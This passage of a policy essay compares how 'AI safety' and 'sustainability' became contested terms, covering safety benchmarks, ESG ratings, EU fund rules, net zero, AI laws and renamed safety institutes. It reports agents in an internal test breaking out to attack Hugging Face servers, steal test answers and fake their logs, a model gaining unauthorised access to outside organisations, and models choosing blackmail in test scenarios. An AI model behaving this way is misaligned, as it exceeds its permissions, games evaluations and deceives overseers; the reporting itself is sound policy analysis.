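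| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user wants | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks examined in one study mostly tracked models' general ability. A developer could therefore report better safety scores on those benchmarks by training a larger model, without doing any new safety work. That would be a form of safetywashing even if nobody intended it.

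One of their examples shows how a reasonable measure can mislead. A model is well calibrated if it is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Suppose model A is right on 90% of questions and always reports 90% confidence, while model B is right on 60% and always reports 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated. But their Brier scores are:

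- Model A: 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09
- Model B: 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

Model A looks far better at expressing uncertainty, but it is better only at answering questions. Among the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure that isolates calibration had a correlation of only 20.1%.

A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful, since people are better off if a model repeats fewer medical myths, whatever the reason. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that larger models alone will not solve. Their result for weapons is also true almost by construction, as they acknowledge, because a model that knows more biology will know more dangerous biology. But the table shows that general progress in AI advances some of the aims included in "safety" and sets back others.

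The models in that study are now old, and later research has mostly tested *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Models that did better on tests of knowledge also did better at ordinary retail tasks, with a correlation of 0.60 on a scale from −1 to 1. They were also somewhat more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios. The correlation between knowledge and avoiding those acts was −0.44 among 21 models but only −0.16 in an expanded group of 40, so it may not hold for models in general. Resistance to jailbreaks had almost no relation to knowledge among the original 21 models.

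Other studies also found weak links between capability and safety. In *PropensityBench* (2025), the correlation between a model's general quality and its safety was about 0.10. *AcademiClaw* (2026) found little relation between how safely each of six models behaved on a task and how well it did the task. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), by contrast, models that followed instructions better were generally safer too. But that comparison left out attempts that the agents failed to carry out, so it does not cover everything the weaker models did.

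Which model ranks as safest can also depend on the benchmark. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models on three benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B ranked safest on the benchmark that measures how often models refuse or fail to carry out harmful tasks, though counting failures as safe may overstate a weak model's safety. The same model was the worst at recognising harmless records of agents' behaviour, judging only 4% of them correctly.

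### Attention to extinction and to present harms

Critics of the narrow sense of AI safety mainly argue that talk of extinction takes money, talent and public attention away from harms that AI already causes, especially to marginalised people. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about public attention.

They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans, and recorded their hypotheses in advance. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were or how much they would matter, depending on the experiment.

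If extinction stories distracted people, those who read them should have worried less about immediate harms than the control group did. In the first experiment, readers of these stories rated AI as slightly more capable of causing such harms, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. In the second, they thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third and largest experiment, with 4,800 people, did not reproduce that drop. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever stories they had read.

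This is decent evidence that a few headlines do not distract the public. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and concludes from the experiments that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". But participants could rate both dangers highly, while a foundation that spends more of its budget on one has less left for the other. The complaint is largely about how funders divide grants and ministers divide their time, which Hoes and Gilardi did not study.

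Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that people become more concerned about AI when they hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. If so, campaigners who fear extinction have a reason to support work on present harms, because it might help their own cause.

### Researchers who rarely work together

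Competition for grants may also lead researchers to distrust each other. Several studies have looked for a split between AI safety and AI ethics. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller used lists of safety and ethics keywords, and then a language model, to select 6,442 relevant papers from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified a paper as purely safety or purely ethics if all its matching keywords came from one list, and classified authors by their papers. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same camp.

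The split is probably less deep than this figure suggests. By the same method, 51% of those authors were "mixed", meaning their papers matched keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the two camps depend on a few go-betweens, because the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the camps. But the figure was still 86.4% when they assigned the labels at random, and a few prolific people connect everybody in most academic fields.

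Their more convincing result shows a real but modest separation between the camps. A chain of up to five co-authorships connects 16.9% of the possible pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% if the labels were random.

The two fields mostly work apart, but few of their papers show open hostility. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined 3,555 papers, about half from each field. A language model scored how much each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas, and the researchers checked a sample of the scores. Of the papers with a full text, 95.4% did little of either. Of the rest, 72 put the two fields' concerns side by side without discussing their disagreements, 59 seriously tried to connect them, and 32 confronted the other field. Ethics papers were over four times as likely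 as safety papers to confront the other field, for example by arguing that fears of losing control assume abilities that existing systems often lack.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the 95.4% as disengaged, which they define as deliberately refusing to discuss the tensions. Their scores can't show whether an omission was deliberate. Someone writing about how image software copes with noise may have no reason to mention hiring discrimination. Researchers are usually more polite in papers than on social media, though, so 32 may understate the hostility.

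Differences in training could explain much of the disagreement between safety and ethics researchers. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers from the two fields and found that those with technical backgrounds placed less value on research with human subjects and collaborated less across disciplines. The team recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring the fields together, so researchers outside it may differ even more.

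The two fields' aims seem largely compatible. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both study how to explain a model's behaviour, how to make benchmarks reliable and how to govern AI. The papers that engaged most with the other field, whether to connect with it or attack it, often dealt with which human values AI should follow. Researchers disagree about those values, but they can do so while working on the same problem.

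### Building advanced AI or stopping

A society could work on both reducing AI bias and preventing extinction, though the two may compete for money. But it has to choose whether to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. That choice is the closest match in AI to the conflict between growth and limits in sustainable development.

In October 2025, a public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably. In September 2026, members of the US Congress introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Meanwhile, the leading companies have continued to build more capable models and say they can do so safely.

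People who want AI built carefully and people who don't want it built at all both appeal to safety. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company executives signed a statement, which Hoes and Gilardi quote, calling reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement didn't specify how to reduce the risk, so people who wanted opposite policies could sign it.

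The argument for green growth depends on efficiency improving faster than the economy grows, and the argument for building AI safely similarly depends on methods of control improving faster than AI's abilities. Both arguments also let an existing industry carry on. But governments can measure emissions in tonnes every year and see that they are behind. AI developers have no agreed measure of safety, as the conflicting benchmarks show, so they could fall behind without knowing it.

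The two cases also differ in what one party can achieve alone. A country that makes only half the emission cuts it should make still reduces warming a little, whereas an AI company that stops building may only leave the work to its rivals. Suppose a company thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% if it keeps building, 12% if it stops and less careful rivals go on, and 1% if everybody stops. It should want everybody to stop but refuse to stop alone. Anthropic's behaviour fits this reasoning. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and that September its chief executive supported a general slowdown. Critics can reply that every company may believe it is the careful one, and that each has a financial reason to believe it.

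If the company is sincere, it and the campaigners want the same outcome and disagree about what to do until they can get it. An enforceable agreement could settle that disagreement, but it would not satisfy people who think the danger is small and the benefits large. If superintelligence would bring a cure for a common cancer ten years sooner, a ten-year ban would lead to the deaths of patients whom the cure would have saved. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a million will not accept those deaths to avoid it.

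The October 2025 statement narrows the disagreement by making the ban conditional. A supporter who expects scientists to reach a consensus within a decade wants a delay, while one who thinks they never will wants, in effect, a permanent ban. Both can support the same text, and they would discover their disagreement only when somebody proposed lifting the ban.

People also divide differently over whether to build advanced AI than they do between safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller cite three signs that the two communities share a critique of unconstrained AI: broad support for a moratorium in 2023, and the founding of both the Distributed AI Research Institute and the company Safe Superintelligence. But Timnit Gebru, who founded the institute, publicly criticised the letter calling for the moratorium, and Safe Superintelligence exists to build superintelligence, which the 2025 statement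 would prohibit.

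## What happens when a term is defined and policed

A precise definition may stop people from applying a popular word to whatever they were already doing, but it cannot settle whether to build superintelligence or how fast a rich country should grow. The best evidence on the effect of definitions comes from finance, where regulators have begun to regulate terms that companies had used freely for years.

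### Company ratings that disagree

Investors use "ESG", short for environmental, social and governance, when they judge companies on matters such as pollution, working conditions and honest management. Many buy ESG ratings from specialised agencies, each with its own idea of a good company.

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings from six leading agencies. The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. An investor who wants only well-rated companies will therefore choose quite different ones depending on which agency's ratings they buy. Credit ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, which cover the narrower question of whether a borrower will repay, have a correlation above 0.9.

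To find out why, the researchers sorted all the agencies' indicators into one common set of categories. They then divided the disagreement into three parts:

- Measurement accounted for 56%. Two agencies may both rate how a company treats its workers, but one looks at how many leave and the other at how many sue.
- Scope accounted for 38%. One agency may count a company's political lobbying while another ignores it.
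- Weight, meaning how much each category matters in the total, accounted for only 6%.

Suppose a factory is the only employer in its town. The first agency measures working conditions by staff turnover and gives the factory 80 out of 100, because few workers leave. The second counts workers' lawsuits and gives it 30, because many have sued. Both agencies include working conditions in the rating and give them the same weight, but their scores differ because they measure different things. Berg and colleagues also found that an agency's overall opinion of a company influenced the scores it gave that company in particular categories.

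These results make it less likely that a definition would end the confusion. If a regulator fixed the list of categories and their weights, roughly half of the disagreement would remain. The regulator could also prescribe the indicators, but Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose this because they think it would make an imperfect measure permanent, let companies manipulate their scores, and remove the incentive to find better measures. They also found that the existing ratings contain some useful information, especially about stock returns, so a term can still have meaning when it is measured badly.

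### The rule on fund names

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which regulates financial markets in the European Union, set conditions for using "sustainable" and similar words in the names of investment funds.

According to the law firm Walkers (2023), the share of ordinary European investment funds with an ESG word in their names rose from under 3% in 2013 to 14% in 2023. Fund managers had an incentive to add such words. ESMA (2025) reports that funds that added one attracted extra money over the following quarters, compared with other funds.

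ESMA published its guidelines in May 2024 and gave existing funds until 21 May 2025 to comply or change their names. A fund with an ESG word in its name must use at least 80% of its investments to meet its stated environmental or social aims. If the word is environmental or refers to sustainability, the fund must also exclude companies that earn more than 1% of their revenue from hard coal, 10% from oil or 50% from gas.

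Funds that call themselves "sustainable" must also invest "meaningfully" in sustainable investments. That word was so vague that ESMA had to explain in December 2024 that it meant at least 50%, but Morningstar, which rates funds, reports that Sweden requires 80% and Denmark 85%. EU law also gives managers considerable freedom to decide which investments are sustainable, so two funds can both report 50% using different standards, which makes this requirement much harder to check than the coal limit.

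The rule had an effect. Morningstar estimates that at least 1,450 funds changed their names after January 2024, or about 31% of those the rule covered. ESMA studied almost 1,000 notices that the 25 largest European managers had sent to their investors. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA TRV Risk Analysis* (2025) reports that, among the funds that reacted to the rule, two-thirds changed their names and more than half changed their investment policies, mostly by excluding fossil fuels, so at least a sixth did both. A new policy is weaker evidence of an effect than a sale of shares, though, because a fund that owned no coal companies could promise to avoid them without selling anything.

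Most of the funds that changed their names removed every ESG word, and half of those added other wording instead. A manager can look for a substitute that appeals to the same buyers without triggering the rule. But most funds kept their ESG words. Bioy's *ESMA fund naming guidelines impact ‘more limited than expected’* reports that the number of funds with such names had fallen by only 8% by May 2025, to about 4,220. Some of these had tightened their policies to keep the word, and others already met the conditions. In both cases, a buyer can now learn something definite about the fund's policy on coal from its name.

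### Net zero

"Net zero" was defined numerically from the beginning. A country or company reaches it when it removes as much greenhouse gas from the air as it emits. According to Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025), the world must reach net zero for carbon dioxide in the early 2050s, and for all greenhouse gases about two decades later, to have a realistic chance of limiting warming to near 1.5°C.

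Most of the promises remain in place. Net Zero Tracker's *Intent to integrity* (2025) reports that national net-zero targets still covered 77% of the world economy in September 2025, even though the US federal government had abandoned its own. NewClimate Institute's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025) counted more than 1,900 countries, regions, cities and companies with such a target.

Delivery on net zero has slipped, and so has some of the cooperation among companies. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, whose members had promised to align their lending with net zero, closed in October 2025 after the largest American banks had left. The 2026 edition of Speed & Scale, a scorecard founded by the investor John Doerr, lists 52 targets that the world must meet to reach net zero by 2050. Earth911's *The World Has a Decarbonization Scoreboard. Here's What It Says* reports that only six are on track or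 already met. That is 12%, compared with 15% for the SDGs. The comparison is rough because different people chose the targets, but it gives no sign that a narrower goal has brought faster progress.

The number also left room for evasion because it fixes only the difference between emissions and removals. Suppose two companies each emit 100,000 tonnes a year. The first cuts its emissions to 10,000 tonnes and pays someone to remove 10,000. The second cuts its emissions to 60,000 tonnes and pays for forests that absorb 60,000. Both have reached net zero, but if the second company's forests burn down, most of their carbon returns to the air. Separate targets for cuts and removals would show how much each company relies on removals. Net Zero Tracker found that a third of the companies it assessed planned to rely on forests and other natural removals, while only 4% had set clear, separate targets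 for removals.

### Gas and nuclear power as sustainable investments

A fund manager who dislikes the naming rule can rename the fund, but an energy company that needs billions of euros for a power station has more reason to try to change the definition.

In 2020 the EU created its taxonomy, a classification of economic activities that investors may count as environmentally sustainable. Two years later, the European Commission added some gas and nuclear power. It did so under pressure from countries including France, Poland and Romania, according to Enerdata's *EU court upholds nuclear and gas green label, rejects Austria's challenge*. Environmental groups feared the label would give the two industries access to billions of euros in state aid and cheaper private finance, as Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear, Gas Win EU Court Boost in Blow to Green Groups* (2025) reports.

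The conditions for gas are precise but not strict. A gas plant qualifies if it causes less than 100 grams of greenhouse gas per kilowatt-hour over its life cycle, which an ordinary plant cannot achieve. But a plant that gets its permit by the end of 2030 can qualify in other ways, such as by keeping its direct emissions to an average of 550 kilograms a year for each kilowatt of capacity over 20 years. A plant that emits 350 grams per kilowatt-hour could meet this limit by running for about 1,570 hours a year, or 18% of the time. A plant that qualifies this way must also replace a dirtier plant and switch to low-carbon gas by the end of 2035.

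There is a reasonable case for such a plant because it could replace coal and provide electricity when there is little wind or sun. Austria nevertheless challenged the decision in court. The EU's General Court dismissed the case in September 2025 and ruled that nuclear and gas activities "can, under certain conditions, contribute substantially" to limiting climate change (Court of Justice of the EU, *Austria’s action against the inclusion of nuclear energy and fossil gas*, 2025). The judges accepted that nuclear power has near-zero emissions and that other low-carbon sources were not available on a large enough scale. Austria appealed (Vindobona, *Austria Appeals Against Taxonomy Ruling in Dispute over “Green” Nuclear Power*).

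Leonore Gewessler, Austria's climate minister when the country first sued, had warned that the EU would be "harnessed to the cart of the fossil fuel and nuclear lobby". The renewable energy industry also lobbied. Its federation, EREF (2025), called the judgment a "blank cheque for gas and nuclear", but its members had an interest in the outcome because they would have to share green finance with both industries.

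Nobody had needed to lobby over the Brundtland commission's definition in this way, because the owner of almost any power station could already claim to meet it. Once money depended on the word, industries and governments fought over its meaning. The later definition did not prevent capture, but it let opponents challenge a particular decision in court.

### Legal terms for the gravest AI risks

Legislators have chosen narrower terms for the most serious risks from the most capable models, rather than trying to define "AI safety" as a whole. This is roughly what people who want separate names for separate problems recommend.

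The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, can spread widely, and significantly affects the European market. The effect can come either from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of victims. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that, in practice, developers must address cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights.

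California's SB 53, which allows the state to fine developers for violating their own safety frameworks, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of three ways, which *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* summarises as help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous crime and loss of control.

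New York's legislature first passed its RAISE Act with a different term, "critical harm", which required at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The state amended the act in March 2026, and New York and California now use the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

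| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Systemic risk | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk |
| Calculations used to train the model | Over 10²⁵ (presumed to pose the risk) | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ |
| Minimum harm | No figure | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Same as California |
| Time to report a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or less if there is imminent danger | 72 hours |
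| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Status in December 2026 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Enacted, in force from 1 January 2027 |

Which harms count depends on the term a law uses. Suppose banks use an advanced model that unfairly refuses loans to a million people. This could be a systemic risk in Europe, since it threatens fundamental rights on a large scale, but it is not a catastrophic risk in California or New York. A chatbot whose bad medical advice kills 60 people one at a time is not a catastrophic risk in those states either, because the deaths are not a single incident.

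However, the EU has postponed part of its broader coverage. Its rules for certain "high-risk" systems, including software for hiring and lending, will not apply until December 2027. European officials can already act on loss of control, but until then they cannot use the rules written for a biased hiring system.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* argues that the catastrophic-risk standard turns an abstract debate about safety into a duty. The law does require developers to publish a framework and report incidents, but its standard for the risk itself is less definite. It gives numbers for the size of the harm but not for its probability, so a developer still has to decide whether a one-in-a-million chance of 51 deaths is "material".

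### The Hugging Face hack

During an internal cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents used a software flaw to reach the internet. About 1,200 agents found a shared message board, and 700 joined an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Mission Local. They were in effect trying to steal the answers to the test, and they faked parts of their activity logs. This was a small, clear case of loss of control, one of the concerns listed in SB 53.

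On 10 August a California emergency official, Jonathan Snow, told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Under SB 53, loss of control is reportable if it causes death or bodily injury, and the hack injured nobody. Dangerous deception by a model can also be reportable, but only if it happens outside an evaluation, and these agents were being evaluated.

Legislators had narrowed the bill before they passed it. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, one amendment restricted several kinds of incident to those that actually result in harm, and another cut the highest penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by technology companies. As in the dispute over gas, an industry could gain a great deal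 from small changes in wording.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the hack. He was defending that vetoed bill while running for Congress, so his opinion is hardly neutral. New York has copied California's condition, and Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes loss of control there as reportable if it causes death or bodily injury. A similar hack in 2027 might therefore go unreported in both states.

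The broader European term gave officials more grounds to act. OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act, according to Euractiv, but Brando Benifei, a leading member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. OpenAI received one, as did Anthropic, one of whose models had gained access to three outside organisations without permission.

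Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). A likely difficulty is that the act governs models on the European market, while OpenAI's agents were running in an internal test. California's threshold was clear, so its officials could determine within weeks that they had no right to a report. European officials have been able to investigate, but a court may eventually rule that they had no power to do so.

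California's clear answer at least made the gap easy to identify. OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, have since called for a stronger SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, advises California to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### The four tests

The narrow American term has attracted a surprisingly large coalition. Civil society groups, labour organisations, AI safety groups and Anthropic all supported California's SB 53. New York then replaced its own definition with California's, and Illinois has a similar law that starts in 2027. But the law's light duties probably explain the coalition's size as much as the term does. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would also have required outside audits and a way to shut models down.

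None of the three definitions rules out much by itself. A developer in California must publish how it approaches catastrophic risk, but the state does not set the level of risk at which it must stop. The European Commission has stronger powers. A spokesman said in September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Its fines can also be much larger. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could owe $1.5 billion in Europe, compared with a $1 million fine in California.

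All three laws have changed organisations modestly. New York's new oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), and in November the state's attorney general created a unit to enforce the act. The European unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

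It is less clear whether outsiders will be able to tell when a developer fails to comply. A fixed deadline lets officials prove that a developer reported an incident late, but only if they know the incident happened. At the August hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. New York has exempted incident reports from its public records law, so a New Yorker who wants to know whether an AI developer reported an incident on time will have to rely on the officials who received the report. By contrast, an investor can look up whether a "sustainable" fund owns shares in a coal company.

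## Is the term "AI safety" being emptied, split or dropped?

While legislators were defining "systemic" and "catastrophic" risk, governments were removing the word "safety" from the names of the AI safety bodies and meetings they had set up.

| | Original name | Later names |
|---|---|---|
| British institute | AI Safety Institute (2023) | AI Security Institute (February 2025) |
| American institute | AI Safety Institute (2023) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June 2025), then Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (autumn 2026) |
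| The institutes' network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (December 2025) |
| Summits | AI Safety Summit (2023) | AI Seoul Summit (2024), AI Action Summit (2025), AI Impact Summit (2026) |

These changes could mean any of three things for "AI safety":

- *Emptied*: people keep using the term, but it no longer rules anything out. A company could sign a "safety" pledge and carry on exactly as before.
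- *Split*: people give parts of the subject their own names, staff and budgets. A team working on bioweapons and a team working on bias would both continue, but under different names.
- *Dropped*: people stop using the term. The work may stop as well or continue under another name, so a new sign on the door settles very little.

### From safety to action to impact

The AI summits were the first to drop the word "safety". South Korea left it out of its summit's title in May 2024, before the change of government in Washington. The words used in later titles, "action" and "impact", are also looser than "safety", since an AI system's impact can include putting a million people out of work.

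About 60 countries, including France, China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at the Paris summit in February 2025. They wanted AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", so safety was only one of seven goals. Britain and the United States refused to sign, as Say recalls in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity and said too little about national security, while Vice President Vance attacked excessive regulation in his Paris speech. The list of signatories therefore doesn't reliably show which governments cared about safety, because Britain wanted more attention to dangerous uses of AI.

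A year later in New Delhi, 86 countries, this time including the United States, endorsed a declaration that favoured secure and trustworthy AI but contained no concrete commitments. The summit declarations have therefore gained signatories while requiring less of them. This is the clearest case since 2025 of the term "AI safety" being emptied.

### The British institute

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute three days after the Paris summit. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and will concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also quotes Kyle as saying the institute's work "won't change".

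In 2023 the institute's stated goal was to explore "all the risks", including social harms, as eWeek points out, and its early list of properties to test included biased outputs and discrimination. That is hard to reconcile with the claim by Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, that its focus had been on security from the start. He may be right about how its staff spent most of their time, but the government had promised something broader.

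In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) said his department would deal with bias through a programme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through work on checking AI products. This is a split, at least on paper, and close to what people who want separate names for separate problems had recommended. But the parts were very unequal. The government had launched the Fairness Innovation Challenge in 2023 with up to £400,000, less than a hundredth of what the institute now spends in a year.

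Kyle also told the committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from criminals who misuse them, so "security" did not exclude loss of control. The institute has kept working on loss of control. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 29 November 2026 the institute's leaders wrote to the prime minister that there were "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend. Despite its new name, the institute has also studied subjects that have little to do with national security. In December 2025 it reported that a third of the British people it had surveyed had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year.

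The UK institute's partnership with a defence laboratory doesn't by itself show that Britain was turning towards military uses of advanced AI, although the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) read it that way. Kyle described the partnership's purpose as assessing what dangerous science the models could help with, and an institute that tests AI models for chemical weapons risks needs to consult people who understand those weapons.

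### The American institute

In the United States the change went further. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* said in June 2025 that the renamed centre would examine "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The old institute's mandate had extended to privacy and workforce skills. "Demonstrable" is an awkward limit for a body that is supposed to look ahead, because nobody can demonstrate a loss of control until a model has escaped it in some way. (OpenAI's agents arguably supplied the demonstration a year later, when they attacked Hugging Face.)

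The centre also got tasks that have little to do with safety. It was to assess foreign AI systems and the state of international competition, oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments, and help ensure American dominance of technical standards. This gives it a conflict of interest, because disclosing a serious flaw in an American model could hurt the industry it is supposed to promote abroad.

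Observers disagreed about how much changed when the US AI Safety Institute was renamed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, reported a statement that called the change a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a shift from reducing long-term risk towards speed and competition.

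The centre's published tests support both of them. In late 2024 the old institute and its British counterpart jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. In September 2025 the renamed centre published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that the most secure of them complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. This was the same sort of technical work, and useful to anyone considering DeepSeek, but the centre had moved from checking American products to comparing a rival's products with them.

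By 2026 the work itself was in trouble. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) reports that the centre hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre has had only an acting director since. It stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials say the White House has asked staff to report to it informally. Some critics fear the White House will soften the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

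The centre needs more money than its current budget of $10 million a year, which is about an eighth of the British institute's and no more than the old institute had in 2024. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June to put the centre into law and authorise funding for it. OpenAI has also asked for more support for the centre. Some testing research still reaches the public through partners. In October the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark for judging the risks of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with the centre.

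Both countries dropped "safety" from their institutes' names within four months of each other. Since then the American centre has gone quiet, while the other institute has stayed well funded and outspoken. The American centre was still publishing evaluations after the name change, and its later decline seems to have more to do with vacant posts and a lack of political support. But the officials who wanted a different name may also have cared less about the work.

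### The network and its technical work

The international network still has its ten founding members, including the United States. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says Britain now coordinates it. The network's new name describes a method, and governments can agree on a method more easily than on an aim.

The method has real content. In the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agree that evaluators should state what they are testing for before they begin, publish enough detail for others to repeat the test, report their uncertainty, and check whether safeguards work in different languages. They also agree that evaluators should decide whether to measure a model's best possible performance or its performance in ordinary use.

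That choice can greatly change a result. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 5% of its attempts. An evaluator who allows one attempt will report a success rate of 5%, but one who allows 20 independent attempts and counts any success will report 64%. A company can use the lower figure to estimate how often an ordinary user will see the behaviour, while a government can use the higher one to judge what a patient criminal could do.

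The members did not settle whether evaluations should use "risk models", meaning theories of how what they measure could lead to real-world harm. Some attendees pointed out that evaluations do not always measure risk. The absence of "safety" from the network's name matters here because a body with that word in its name would eventually have to connect its measurements to harm, while a network for "measurement, evaluation and science" could spend years comparing how well models do mathematics and still fit its name.

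### "Super Intelligence"

In September 2026 President Trump moved to replace the "AI" in "AI safety" too. He told the United Nations that American documents would now refer to "Super Intelligence", and a week later he signed an order requiring the executive branch to use that term or "SI" and not to acknowledge "artificial intelligence". Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, traces the idea to July 2025, when Trump complained that the technology was "not artificial, it's genius". The State Department told diplomats to change their documents. Elon Musk said he would rename his AI company, and Mark Zuckerberg used the new term in a call with investors.

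Trump ordered US agencies to call AI "super intelligence" before the term was defined, and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate.

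The proposals to ban superintelligence depend on the term's older and much narrower meaning. In official American usage, the term now covers spam filters, so campaigners for a ban must first explain that they don't mean those, and opponents can pretend not to understand. Legislators can avoid the problem by writing their own definition into a bill, though few voters will read it.

Meanwhile, "AI safety" has survived in ordinary speech. The Associated Press still called the American body "the US center for AI safety" in November 2026, seventeen months after it lost that name. Two months earlier, National Public Radio had published a guide, *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), which describes a range of competing voices rather than two opposing sides. Its illustration includes Timnit Gebru, Dario Amodei and the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon. Journalists evidently still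 find the term useful, but they use it to name a debate that includes all three, and people can take part in a debate without agreeing on an aim.

### What became of "responsible AI"

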